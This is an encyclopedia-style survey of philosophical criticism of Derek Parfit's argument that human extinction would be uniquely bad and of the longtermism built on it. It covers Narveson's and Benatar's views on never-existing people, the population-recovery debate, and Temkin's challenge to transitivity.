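# Critics of Derek Parfit's argument about human extinction and of longtermism

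## Parfit's argument about extinction and what longtermism takes from it

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher whose work shaped population ethics, the field that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. At the end of his first book, he argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than a war killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all later human history. This Extinction argument became a starting point for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Some critics deny that anything is lost when people never come to exist, others doubt that outcomes can be ranked in the way the argument requires, and others object to the politics that longtermists have based on it.

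### The three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He considered each worse than the one before, and asked whether the step from peace to 99% or the step from 99% to 100% is bigger. He thought most people would pick the first, but that the second is "very much greater".

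People understandably pick the first difference, because it is 99 times larger when measured in deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion. Killing everyone would add the remaining 80 million.

Parfit's answer rests on how much time humanity could have left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the billion years were a day, ten thousand years would be less than a second. Only the 100% war would prevent people from living in the time that remains. Suppose that just one billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for a century. About ten million people would then be born each year, or 10¹⁶ over a billion years, and the second step would lose more than a million times as many lives as the first. Even if the survivors had only one chance in a thousand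 of reaching such a future, the expected loss from the second step would still be over a thousand times larger.

Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians hold the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, so for them destroying humanity would be a crime because of the happiness it would prevent. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, and thinks the highest achievements are still to come. The argument therefore depends less on utilitarianism than its critics sometimes suppose, though the arithmetic above applies only to the first group's view.

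### How people judge the comparison

Parfit offered no evidence about what most people believe. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put his question to participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and "nuclear war" with "a catastrophe", and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference was greater.

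Some participants saw this plain version. Others saw one of four variants:

- the victims were zebras;
- the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them;
- a short text asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction;
- a "utopia" text stated that humanity, if it survived, would recover and live for a very long time in a world better in every conceivable way.

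The table gives the share who judged the second difference greater, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not run | not run |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not run | not run |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not run | not run |
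| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues explain the result by saying that people think of the victims and forget the long run. The zebra and reminder results fit this explanation in both general samples. The sterilisation result is less certain, since the American difference fell just short of statistical significance. The reminder is also a problem because it mentions only considerations that favour one answer, and some participants may have given that answer simply because it seemed expected.

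In a smaller American study in the same paper, 183 people rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their answers averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint. Those who said yes were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad. The utilitarian version of the argument depends on whether adding happy people makes the world better, and many people seem to have no firm view on that.

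The original team ran the American and student replications itself, and no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison of differences. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated only the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. Between 66% and 70% said yes in two American samples and one Chinese sample, compared with 78% in the 2019 study.

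### What the argument assumes

The utopia text handed participants two things that Parfit has to assume. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. **Recovery.** The survivors of a 99% war would rebuild, so that most of the future is still there to lose.
2. **Lives that never begin count as a loss.** For Parfit's second group, achievements that never happen take the place of lives.
3. **Values can be summed and ranked.** Goods spread over a billion years add up, and there is a fact about which of two losses is larger.
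4. **The future would be good on balance.** Otherwise a longer future is nothing to regret.

The third premise is more demanding than it looks. The total view adds up the wellbeing in all lives, as the premise requires, but it also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives.

Parfit was careful about the fourth premise. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that when Parfit returned to the subject in 2011, he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, a much weaker claim than that they will. People can also doubt the premise without being pessimistic about human life. The philosopher Todd May has argued that humans inflict so much suffering on animals, with so little prospect of stopping,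 that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Whether the calculation comes out positive or negative depends on this premise, and the larger the future, the worse an error about it would be.

One can also think extinction terrible without accepting the second premise. Mogensen describes a conservative view on which humanity, like a great work of art, is a valuable thing that already exists and deserves to be preserved. This view gives a reason to prevent extinction, but the reason does not get stronger as the number of future lives increases, so multiplying by that number can't establish Parfit's "very much greater" difference.

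### The step to longtermism

Parfit's argument about extinction compares outcomes. It leaves open whether anyone can change the odds of extinction, what sacrifices that would require, and whether we are obliged to make them, so extinction could be an immense loss without there being anything we should do about it.

Strong longtermism holds that effects on the long-term future usually decide which act is best. Thornley, in a summary of the leading defence of the view, separates a version about the value of our actions from a version about what we should do. That defence is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the future is vast and, separately, that we can affect it. They estimate that the expected number of future lives is about 10²⁴ and that spending $100 on biosecurity saves 200 million lives in expectation.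 These figures imply that the $100 reduces the chance of extinction by about two in ten million billion, so the estimated benefit is large almost entirely because the number of future lives is so large.

Someone can accept Parfit's comparison without accepting longtermism. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, doubt that we are likely to influence the far future for the better, because harming is easier than benefiting and side effects therefore tend to be bad. The duty version of longtermism also needs what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle: when enough value is at stake, ordinary moral constraints and permissions (such as the permission to favour one's own projects) become insignificant. He thinks there are strong grounds to reject this principle. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*,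 object to democratic governments relying on the longtermist argument, since it would justify extreme sacrifice by the present generation. They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes.

Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social priorities on average, below healthcare and poverty. In another of their experiments, a short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not lead participants to give it higher priority.

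### Would humanity recover?

The argument depends heavily on the first premise, which Parfit takes for granted and which gets little discussion. Suppose that after the 99% war the population eventually recovers to a fraction *r* of what it would have been. Almost all the lives at stake are in the future, so on the total view the first step removes a share 1 − *r* of the future and the second removes *r*. The second step is larger only if *r* is above one half, and "very much" larger only if *r* is close to 1. If the population stayed 99% smaller forever, the first step would be 99 times as large as the second, the same ratio as in the count of deaths.

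In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, which became a book chapter in 2025, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept longtermist ethics but question longtermists' assumptions about future population. They imagine governments that care only about people alive now and have allocated their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good. A donor who cares about all generations should then look at what they call the long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a disaster divided by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because it takes 100% of both. A disaster that kills half of humanity and is followed by full recovery has a ratio near zero. If the population instead stays at half forever, the ratio is 1, and preventing that disaster is as good a use of the donor's money as preventing extinction.

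Which of these happens depends on how many children the survivors have, and the standard models disagree:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Fewer people means more land and income for each, families grow, and the population returns to its ceiling. Recovery holds.
- In the social determinants model, custom fixes family size. Survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the gap never closes.
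- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, scarce labour raises wages. People can afford more children, but time spent raising them costs more in lost earnings. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration the second effect wins for any shock that kills more than about 13% of people, and the long-run loss is then proportionally larger than the initial one.

These cases leave factories and farmland intact. If a war destroyed half the people and half the capital, wages and wealth per person would stay the same, so fertility would not change and the population would stay 50% lower. In a later summary, Alexandrie adds that if natural resources are lost in the same proportion, none of the three models predicts recovery.

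Alexandrie and Eden estimate the cost of an intervention to show that money could buy such effects. Saving a life with malaria bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the extra person makes every later generation proportionally larger, $100 yields about 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives, roughly a thousand times the biosecurity estimate. They rightly warn against taking this figure literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely.

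That is also the main objection to the paper. A disaster permanently lowers the population only if resources never limit population growth again. If they do at some point in the next million years, the population catches up to where it would have been, provided the resources survived the disaster. Alexandrie and Eden mention two ways this could happen, evolutionary selection for larger families and machine labour expanding until it runs short of energy or land, but they note that fertility is now below replacement in many countries. Another weak point is the assumption about governments. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, relative to the current lives at risk, preventing extinction may still be the better use of money. The disasters are also hard to separate in practice, because money for pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of both mild outbreaks and the worst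 ones.

A cautious reader might not want to settle the recovery question by fertility models alone, since there are reasons on the other side that don't concern fertility. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) argues that our civilisation has used up the easily reached resources, which might make it much harder to rebuild. The fertility models are less of a problem for Parfit's second group, because eighty million people could still do mathematics. For utilitarians, whether humanity would recover is an open empirical question, and Parfit's claim of a "very much greater" difference depends on the answer.

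### Clare's choice and the non-identity problem

Most of the philosophical argument has been about the second premise. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Human history then ends, and nobody dies early. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for someone. The empty future is worse for nobody, so on this view it is not bad.

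Parfit thought this deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and he tested the view on a smaller case. Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease that kills at forty but whose life will be well worth living. Or she can wait two months and conceive a child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to say who is worse off, because had she waited, she would have had a different child and the one who lives to forty would never have existed.

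This is the non-identity problem. A choice can lead to worse lives and yet be worse for no one, because different people would otherwise have existed. Parfit compares Clare with two other women. Ruth is already pregnant and refuses a painless treatment that would give her child eighty years of life instead of forty. She wrongs that child in the ordinary way. Any child Sarah has will live only to forty, and most people think it is permissible for her to have one. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so the objection to Clare's act must rest on the other child she could have had, not on how she treats the child she has.

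A cheap energy policy that worsens global warming also changes who meets whom and when they conceive. After a few centuries, the floods and droughts it causes will kill people who would never have existed under the cleaner policy. Parfit concluded that it makes no moral difference that such choices are worse for no one. Others take a middle position, on which we have reasons to avoid these effects, but weaker ones than if the effects were worse for particular people. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that a choice like Clare's makes things go worse but denies that it is wrong. His reply doesn't affect the Extinction argument, but it challenges longtermism, which depends on our having a duty to make the future go better as well as on the value of doing so.

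Clare's case supports the Extinction argument less than it may seem to, because she will have one child whatever she chooses, whereas the choice about extinction is between many people existing and none. Parfit treated these as separate questions. One can believe that, if someone is going to exist, it had better be the person with the longer life, and still doubt that it is better for more people to exist at all. To extend his reasoning from Clare's case to extinction, Parfit needed the further claim that people can benefit from being caused to exist.

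## Narveson and Benatar on people who never exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) denied that anyone benefits from being brought into existence in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, published seventeen years before *Reasons and Persons*. He was answering the common objection that utilitarianism requires people to have as many children as they can, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson replied that this misreads the theory. If he is right, utilitarians have no reason to count the people who would never be born among the losses from a war that kills everyone.

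### Duties need someone to owe them to

Narveson took the classical utilitarian principle to be that "everyone should be as happy as possible". This means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. The principle applies to everyone who lives now or will live later, but it does not require anyone to produce more people.

Narveson argued that couples are mistaken if they expect their happy child to increase the general happiness. He compared them to the king of an imaginary country, Fervia, who announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. Suppose a million Fervians at level 5 are joined by a million Martians at level 9. The average rises from 5 to 7, but no original Fervian is any happier. The king has changed what "Fervians" refers to halfway through his argument. Similarly,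 when a happy child is born, everyone else is as happy as before, apart from the child's effects on them, which Narveson counted in the ordinary way. The child isn't happier than before either, since it had no earlier state to compare.

He then argued that people break a duty to relieve suffering only if an actual person suffers whom they have failed to help. They comply with it if they relieve the suffering or if there is no sufferer. Parents who knowingly have a miserable child break this duty, because the child exists and they could have prevented its misery. Parents who decide against having a happy child break no duty, because there is no child whom they have failed to make happy.

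Philosophers now call this result the Asymmetry, the claim that a life's misery counts against creating it, but its happiness does not count in favour. Frick (2014) defends a version of it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, arguing that we have strong moral reason to avoid creating people whose lives we can foresee would be bad overall, whereas the prospect that someone's life would be worth living gives us no moral reason to create that person.

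On his last page Narveson asked whether a universe with people in it would be morally better than one without. He thought not, at least on utilitarian grounds, and considered a preference for the populated universe a matter of taste. In his view, we have duties to people once they exist, but no duty to create new duties, just as the duty to keep promises doesn't oblige anyone to make as many promises as possible.

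Narveson's argument depends heavily on the comparison with promises. Nothing is lost when nobody makes a promise, but he and his opponents disagree about whether the same is true of happiness. He showed that a utilitarian can consistently deny any duty to create happy people, but not that the total view is confused, because people who hold it start from a different principle.

His view still condemns killing everyone alive. A war that did so would be a catastrophe for about 8 billion people, but not for the people who would have been born later. In Parfit's comparison, the first step would then be much larger than the second, as most people think.

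### What Narveson later revised

In 1973 Narveson summed up his position in the slogan that we are in favour of making people happy, "but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls this "the intuition of neutrality" and thinks it is our most common intuition about adding people to the world.

By 2017 Narveson had long since given up utilitarianism, and he no longer sounded neutral about creating happy people. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he answers "of course!" to the question of whether the prospect of a happy life is a good reason to create it. He thinks the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing. He still denies that this is because life benefits those people, since there is nobody on whom parents confer it. He also denies any duty to create them, and holds that society may force people to have children, or stop them, only where their choice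 would harm actual people.

Narveson changed his view on the other half of the Asymmetry too. Because he thinks harm and benefit apply only to people who already exist, he now says it is not generally wrong to have a child who is expected to be miserable, though parents act wrongly if they leave others to bear the costs. He makes an exception for a baby who would foreseeably have a horrible disease and soon die.

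These changes bring him closer to Parfit than the slogan suggests. If it is good that people live good lives, human extinction would prevent something good, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what anyone is obliged to do about it. That disagreement is a bigger problem for longtermism than for Parfit's argument about extinction.

### Existential benefits

In Parfit's case of the thousand-year lives, everyone chooses to be childless and history ends without any killing. On Narveson's 1967 view, there is nothing to object to in this choice. Parfit thought it would be wrong and would probably make things go very much worse.

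To explain why, he used the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea of an existential benefit, the good a person receives by being caused to exist with a life worth living. The standard objection is that something benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us, and never existing would not have been worse for us, because there would have been no "us". Parfit rejected the claim that a benefit requires a worse alternative. Having friends is better than having none, but what makes friendship good is the friendship itself, not the comparison. He thought a good life is good for the person who lives it in the same way.

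He combined this with the Wide Principle, under which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if different people exist in each. This explains why Clare should wait for the child who will live to eighty. It also counts against the thousand-year choice. Eight billion people living a thousand years each would live 8 trillion years in total. If humanity instead continued for a billion years with a billion people alive at any time, people would live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 125,000 times as many.

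Parfit's final version of the principle counts both the total benefit and the benefit to each person. He thought a million people at level 1,000 would be better than a hundred billion at level 1, although the total would be a hundred times smaller. The thousand-year people would each live about ten times as long as their successors, so this version gives some weight to their choice. Parfit thought that a much greater total benefit outweighs a slightly greater benefit to each person, but he offered no general rule for cases in between.

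Parfit also argued against people who count the misery of new people but ignore their happiness. Suppose that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be worse if Sam existed, though never existing would not have been better for Sam, since there would have been no Sam. If his suffering counts without any such comparison, it is hard to see why another person's happiness should need one. Parfit concluded that we must count both, and that at most our reasons to avoid harm are stronger than our reasons to benefit.

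This is a good objection to anyone who accepts existential harms and denies existential benefits, but in 1967 Narveson denied both. He held that giving birth to a child cannot in itself make it miserable or happy, and he derived the Asymmetry from the way people break duties. Parfit replies to that kind of view that people who come to exist with good lives have reason to be grateful, and that it matters to give people such reasons as well as to avoid giving them reasons to complain. Someone who thinks that wrongdoing always requires a victim can accept this and still deny that the thousand-year people act wrongly.

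### Losses that nobody is there to bear

Melinda Roberts accepts existential benefits but rejects the conclusion Parfit drew from them. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) replies to McMahan, who believes that extinction is the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts agrees with him that merely possible people matter for their own sake and that existence can benefit them. But she thinks a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome.

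Roberts counts a person's loss only if that person exists in the outcome where the loss occurs. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts, but the good life that the happy child misses by never being conceived does not. This meets Parfit's charge, because Roberts applies the same rule to both children.

Roberts considers a case close to Parfit's, from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A pill raises everyone's well-being, say from 8 to 10, but leaves them all infertile. On her rule, the good lives that would otherwise have followed do not count against taking it. She supports the rule with a smaller example. If a parent lets an existing child's well-being fall from 10 to 0, having twenty more happy children does not make up for it. That seems right, but it shows only that new happiness cannot compensate for mistreating someone. It could still count when nobody is mistreated.

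Roberts argues that McMahan cannot assume her rule is false, since that is the question at issue, though she does not claim to have proved it. She also quotes a dilemma from the end of his paper. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

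McMahan offers a counterexample in which we could settle a distant planet with many people, most of whom would have good lives and a minority of whom would be miserable. If the misery counts and the happiness does not, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that settling it is permissible, because each possible person would have a high chance of a good life, and we accept such gambles for our own children. But she also says that the outcome in which the miserable people exist is worse than leaving the planet empty. Any long human future will surely contain some miserable lives, so by the same ranking a peaceful extinction would be the better outcome, even if nobody has to choose it.

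### Benatar's argument for dying out

The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts a much stronger version of that conclusion. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues for antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. His best-known argument rests on four claims:

| | If a person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even if nobody enjoys that good |
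| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, unless it deprives someone |

When Benatar calls the absence of pain "good" for someone who never exists, he means that it is better than the presence of pain, judged by the interests of the person who would have existed. On his view, never existing therefore has an advantage over existing when it comes to pain, but existing has no matching advantage when it comes to pleasure, because nobody is deprived of the missing pleasure. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

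Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), defends the four claims as the best explanation of four common judgements:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to refrain because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret having had a suffering child for the child's sake, but they cannot regret, for the sake of a child they never had, that it missed a happy life.
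- We are sad about people who suffer far away, but we don't mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited islands.

The philosopher Rivka Weinberg offered a simpler explanation, much like Narveson's. Only people who exist at some time have interests, so declining to create a happy child sets back nobody's interests. Benatar objected that this considers only what happens when people break the supposed duties to create happy children and to avoid creating miserable ones. When people fulfil them, creating the happy child leaves someone who has gained, but not creating the miserable child leaves nobody who has. Narveson can answer that wrongdoing consists in breaking duties, but this doesn't address which outcome is better, which Benatar also wants to know.

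If every new life is a net harm, each generation adds to the total harm, and the sooner people stop having children the better. Benatar calculates that if each couple has three children, one couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. He would welcome human extinction, but only "as a result of there being no new people". He thinks no life is worth starting but many are worth continuing, so killing people harms them in a way that not creating them does not. He grants that the last generation would bear heavy burdens.

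Benatar needs a firm objection to killing because, by his own count of harms, a war that killed the last 80 million survivors would prevent a vastly larger number of harmful lives. Some critics have accused him of being committed to killing off the species. He denies this, and Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds the denial persuasive but rejects Benatar's argument for antinatalism.

### Can happy lives make up for miserable ones?

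Narveson himself asks Benatar, if the good in a life outweighs the bad, "why isn't that good enough?" Dentists hurt their patients for the sake of healthy teeth, and many old people in great pain still prefer life to death. Benatar would point out that these people already exist and have something to lose. He insists that the amount of pleasure makes no difference, because if pleasure gives existence no advantage over never existing, more pleasure gives it none either. A life of bliss containing one brief pain would then be worse than never existing, which is very hard to believe.

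Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, tries to show where the reasoning fails. The philosopher Nils Holtug had argued that even the ordinary Asymmetry favours extinction, since the misery of some future people would count and the happiness of the rest would not. Mogensen replies that Holtug and Benatar both take it for granted that combining something bad with something neutral always gives a bad result. He compares three outcomes:

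| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life, one good life | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The last outcome is plausibly better than the middle one, because the third person gains more than the second person loses. If adding lives worth living is neutral, adding no one is not better than adding the two modest lives. Adding no one therefore cannot be better than the last outcome either. If it were, it would also be better than the middle one, by transitivity (when one outcome beats a second and the second beats a third, the first must beat the third too). So the good life has offset the bad one, although adding a good life was supposed to be neutral.

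Mogensen takes a neutral addition to make an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. "Neutral" cannot mean "exactly as good" here, because if adding someone at level 5 and adding someone at level 6 were both exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be exactly as good as each other, which is false.

He makes the same point about a single life. Davina could have two periods at level 1, or one at level 5 followed by one at −1. Benatar says that a life with no suffering, like the first, is no worse than never existing. The second life seems better than the first, since the joy more than makes up for the pain. If so, it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering. Benatar could deny that the second life is better, but people who already exist accept such trade-offs all the time.

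Mogensen's solution has a drawback, which he takes from Broome. If one person is at level 5 and adding a second would leave both at 4, similar reasoning implies that the result is not worse, even though the original person has lost something and the addition was neutral. Broome shares the intuition that adding people is neutral, but rejects it for this reason. Roberts avoids Mogensen's argument in a different way. She treats additions as neutral only when no available outcome would be better for any of the people added, and in Mogensen's example the third person could have had 5 instead of 1. She can therefore keep her ranking, but the value of an outcome then depends on which others are available.

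Draper also grants Benatar's four claims but denies that they support his conclusion. Draper holds that pain is bad unconditionally, while a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. A very happy life that includes some pain is therefore better than never existing by the standards that apply if the person exists, but worse by the standards that apply if she doesn't, because her pleasure then has no value. Draper sees no reason to prefer one set of standards and concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable. Never existing is better than a miserable life by both sets of standards, so this view preserves the Asymmetry.

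Neither reply gives Parfit much support. Mogensen and Draper both explain how someone who accepts the Asymmetry can avoid welcoming extinction, but if a future of happy people is merely not worse than no future, its absence is no great loss. Draper does allow that there may be impersonal reasons to want a more perfect world with more happy people in it. Those reasons are close to the ones that moved Parfit's second group, who cared more about human achievements than the sum of happiness.

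### How bad are actual lives?

Benatar has another argument, which doesn't depend on his four claims. He thinks that even the best lives are very bad, and that we fail to notice because we remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adapt to misfortune, and compare our lives with other people's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* reports a reply by David DeGrazia, who suggests that so many people being glad to be alive may be evidence that they are not deluded. The biases Benatar describes are a reason to put less trust in what people say about their own lives, but they don't show that most lives are bad.

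Parfit thought that pessimism of this kind was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. If so, Benatar's claim about the quality of life gives no lasting reason to welcome extinction. Benatar's argument from the four claims would still stand, because it exempts only lives with no suffering at all. Our successors might also fail to prevent suffering that they could prevent. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, so someone sufficiently averse to risk does better to hasten extinction than to prevent it.

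## Temkin on whether outcomes can be ranked

The moral philosopher Larry Temkin was Parfit's first doctoral student and a close friend for forty years. His work bears on the third premise of the Extinction argument, that values can be summed and ranked, and it began with one of Parfit's own puzzles. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Then Do Better, Temkin recalls that as a graduate student in the late 1970s he suggested to Parfit that the puzzle might show that "better than" is not transitive, and that Parfit told him this couldn't be true.

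### The Mere Addition Paradox

The puzzle compares three populations. The levels measure how well people's whole lives go, and lives below zero are not worth living.

| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion at 100 | 100 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 1 billion at 100 and 1 billion at 50 | 150 billion | 75 |
| B | 2 billion at 80 | 160 billion | 80 |

A+ is A with an extra billion people whose lives are well worth living. If the two groups never meet, the original billion lose nothing and nobody has treated the others unfairly, so it is hard to see how the addition could make things worse. Moving from A+ to B takes 20 points from each person in the better-off group and gives 30 to each person in the worse-off group. The total and the average both rise and the inequality disappears, so B seems better than A+. But many people who compare A and B directly prefer A, where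 everyone has a much better life.

If "better than" is transitive, these judgements can't all be right. A being better than B and B better than A+ would make A better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is not worse than A. If the original billion are instead at 101 in A+, the judgements form a full cycle, in which A+ seems better than A, B still seems better than A+, and A still seems better than B.

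The obvious solution is to accept that B is better than A after all, but the same reasoning then applies to B. If we add 2 billion people at level 40 and then bring everyone to 64, the result should be better than B. Each round doubles the population, lowers the level by a fifth and raises the total by 60%. After 21 rounds there are about two million billion people, all just below level 1, and by transitivity this outcome is better than A.

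That is the Repugnant Conclusion, which the total view implies directly because the final population has about 19,000 times as much well-being as A. The paradox shows that people who reject the total view can reach the same conclusion through steps that each look like improvements. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs have shown that avoiding it requires giving something else up.

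Parfit kept transitivity and continued to look for a theory that would avoid the conclusion. *On Theory X and What Matters Most* (2022) argues that he left all the parts of such a theory, and applies them to preventing extinction. But Temkin's *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987) argued that the puzzle had implications Parfit had not realised. His 2012 book, *Rethinking the Good*, claims only that we must give up something that now seems obvious, and that transitivity is one of the candidates, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

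### Values that depend on the alternative

Temkin explains this by saying that some of the things we value are essentially comparative, meaning that how much they count depends on which alternative we compare an outcome with. For example, A+ contains an inequality of 50 points between two groups. This seems harmless when we compare A+ with A, because the gap exists only because there are extra people with good lives, but it seems like a real defect when we compare A+ with B, because the same people could have been equal. Effects on people also depend on the comparison. A+ is worse for the second billion people than B, because they are at 50 rather than 80, but it is not worse for them than A, where they never exist.

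On the more common view, an outcome's value depends only on what the outcome is like in itself. We could then score each outcome and rank them by score, and the ranking would be transitive because the order of numbers is. If Temkin is right, A+ may have no single score.

Temkin's best-known example involves only one person. He asks audiences whether they would prefer one pain or a very slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain. He then describes two very long lives, one with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, the other with 16 bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone chooses the life without torture. But a series of lives, each with a slightly milder and much longer pain than the one before, connects the two. If people give their first answer at every step, then by transitivity the life with torture is better.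 He thinks we add pains up when they are similar in intensity, but not when one would ruin a life and the other would hardly affect it.

Defenders of transitivity often reply that nobody can imagine such long stretches of time, and that our feelings about huge quantities are a poor guide to their value. This reply is reasonable, and it fits Parfit's Extinction argument, in which he also asks readers to trust arithmetic over their first reaction. But people who dismiss the reluctance to add up mosquito bites will find it harder to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, which also depends on adding up a vast number of very small amounts of value.

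### Tom, Dick and Harry

Parfit answered Temkin in the unfinished paper he submitted the day before he died in 2017. He imagined three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| Y | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| Z | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

Three outcomes, X, Y and Z, each give one person 80 years of life and another person 60. If an outcome is worse than another whenever it is worse for someone and better for no one, then X is worse than Y because it is worse for Tom, Y is worse than Z because it is worse for Harry, and Z is worse than X because it is worse for Dick. Parfit thought that this cycle came from a mistake in the principle, which ignores anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes being compared. All three outcomes are equally good because they contain lives of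 the same lengths.

The principle also gives the wrong result in simple comparisons between two outcomes. In one, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50, while in the other, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. On this principle, the first outcome is worse because Kate loses ten years, and Mary's 70 years don't count.

Temkin had suggested saving the principle by letting the comparison between outcomes depend on which others are possible. If only X and Y are possible, X is worse. If Z is possible too, all three are equally good, because each is worse for one person by the same amount. Parfit replied that the goodness of outcomes can't vary like this. He thought it better for ten people to survive than for five, whether or not anyone could have saved them.

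Parfit thought that the rightness of an act can depend on the alternatives. You may either take or refuse a risk to your own life to save a stranger. But if you could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to take it and save only one. Similarly, if only X and Y are possible, Tom has a justified complaint against anyone who chooses X. If Z is also possible, nobody has such a complaint, since one of the three people loses twenty years whichever outcome is chosen.

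This is a good answer to the cases about who exists, but it doesn't help with the torture example, where the same person exists throughout. Temkin (2014) agrees in *Reply to Horta* that such cases don't depend on person-affecting principles. Parfit also conceded that his own view, that a greater total of benefits is in one way better, might be a premise in stronger arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion.

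### Can transitivity survive?

Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that transitivity can survive even if value is comparative. The judgements in the Mere Addition Paradox come from three separate choices: between A and B, between B and A+, and between A+ and A. If all three outcomes were available at once, the ranking could still be transitive.

Handfield thinks this is the kind of transitivity that matters for decisions, because it guarantees that at least one option is no worse than any other. In a cycle, every option is worse than some other option. Someone who kept trading for the better option would pay to swap A for A+, then A+ for B, then B for A, and end up with A and less money.

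In his reply to the philosopher Oscar Horta, Temkin already allows for this possibility. He counts transitivity as failing even if it merely "fails to apply" across different sets of alternatives, because we could then no longer infer how A compares with A+ from how the other two pairs compare. Handfield thinks Temkin overrates such inferences.

Handfield would rather accept that some outcomes cannot be ranked against each other. If A+ and A cannot be ranked, B can be better than A+ without being better than A, and the argument no longer leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. We would still have to give up the view that A is better than B. This solution is also hard to apply when the original billion people rise to 101, because everyone in A then gains and the extra people have good lives.

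Transitivity could fail even if Temkin's explanation is wrong. *Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz 2022) shows that cycles can arise even if every outcome has a fixed value, as long as that value has several dimensions that don't simply add up. Suppose we rank populations by their totals when their averages are less than 30 points apart, and by their averages otherwise. (Muñoz's example uses a gap of 99.) Then B ranks above A, and a population of 4 billion people at 64 ranks above B, but A ranks above that population. Parfit's second group, who value several different things, might face such cycles.

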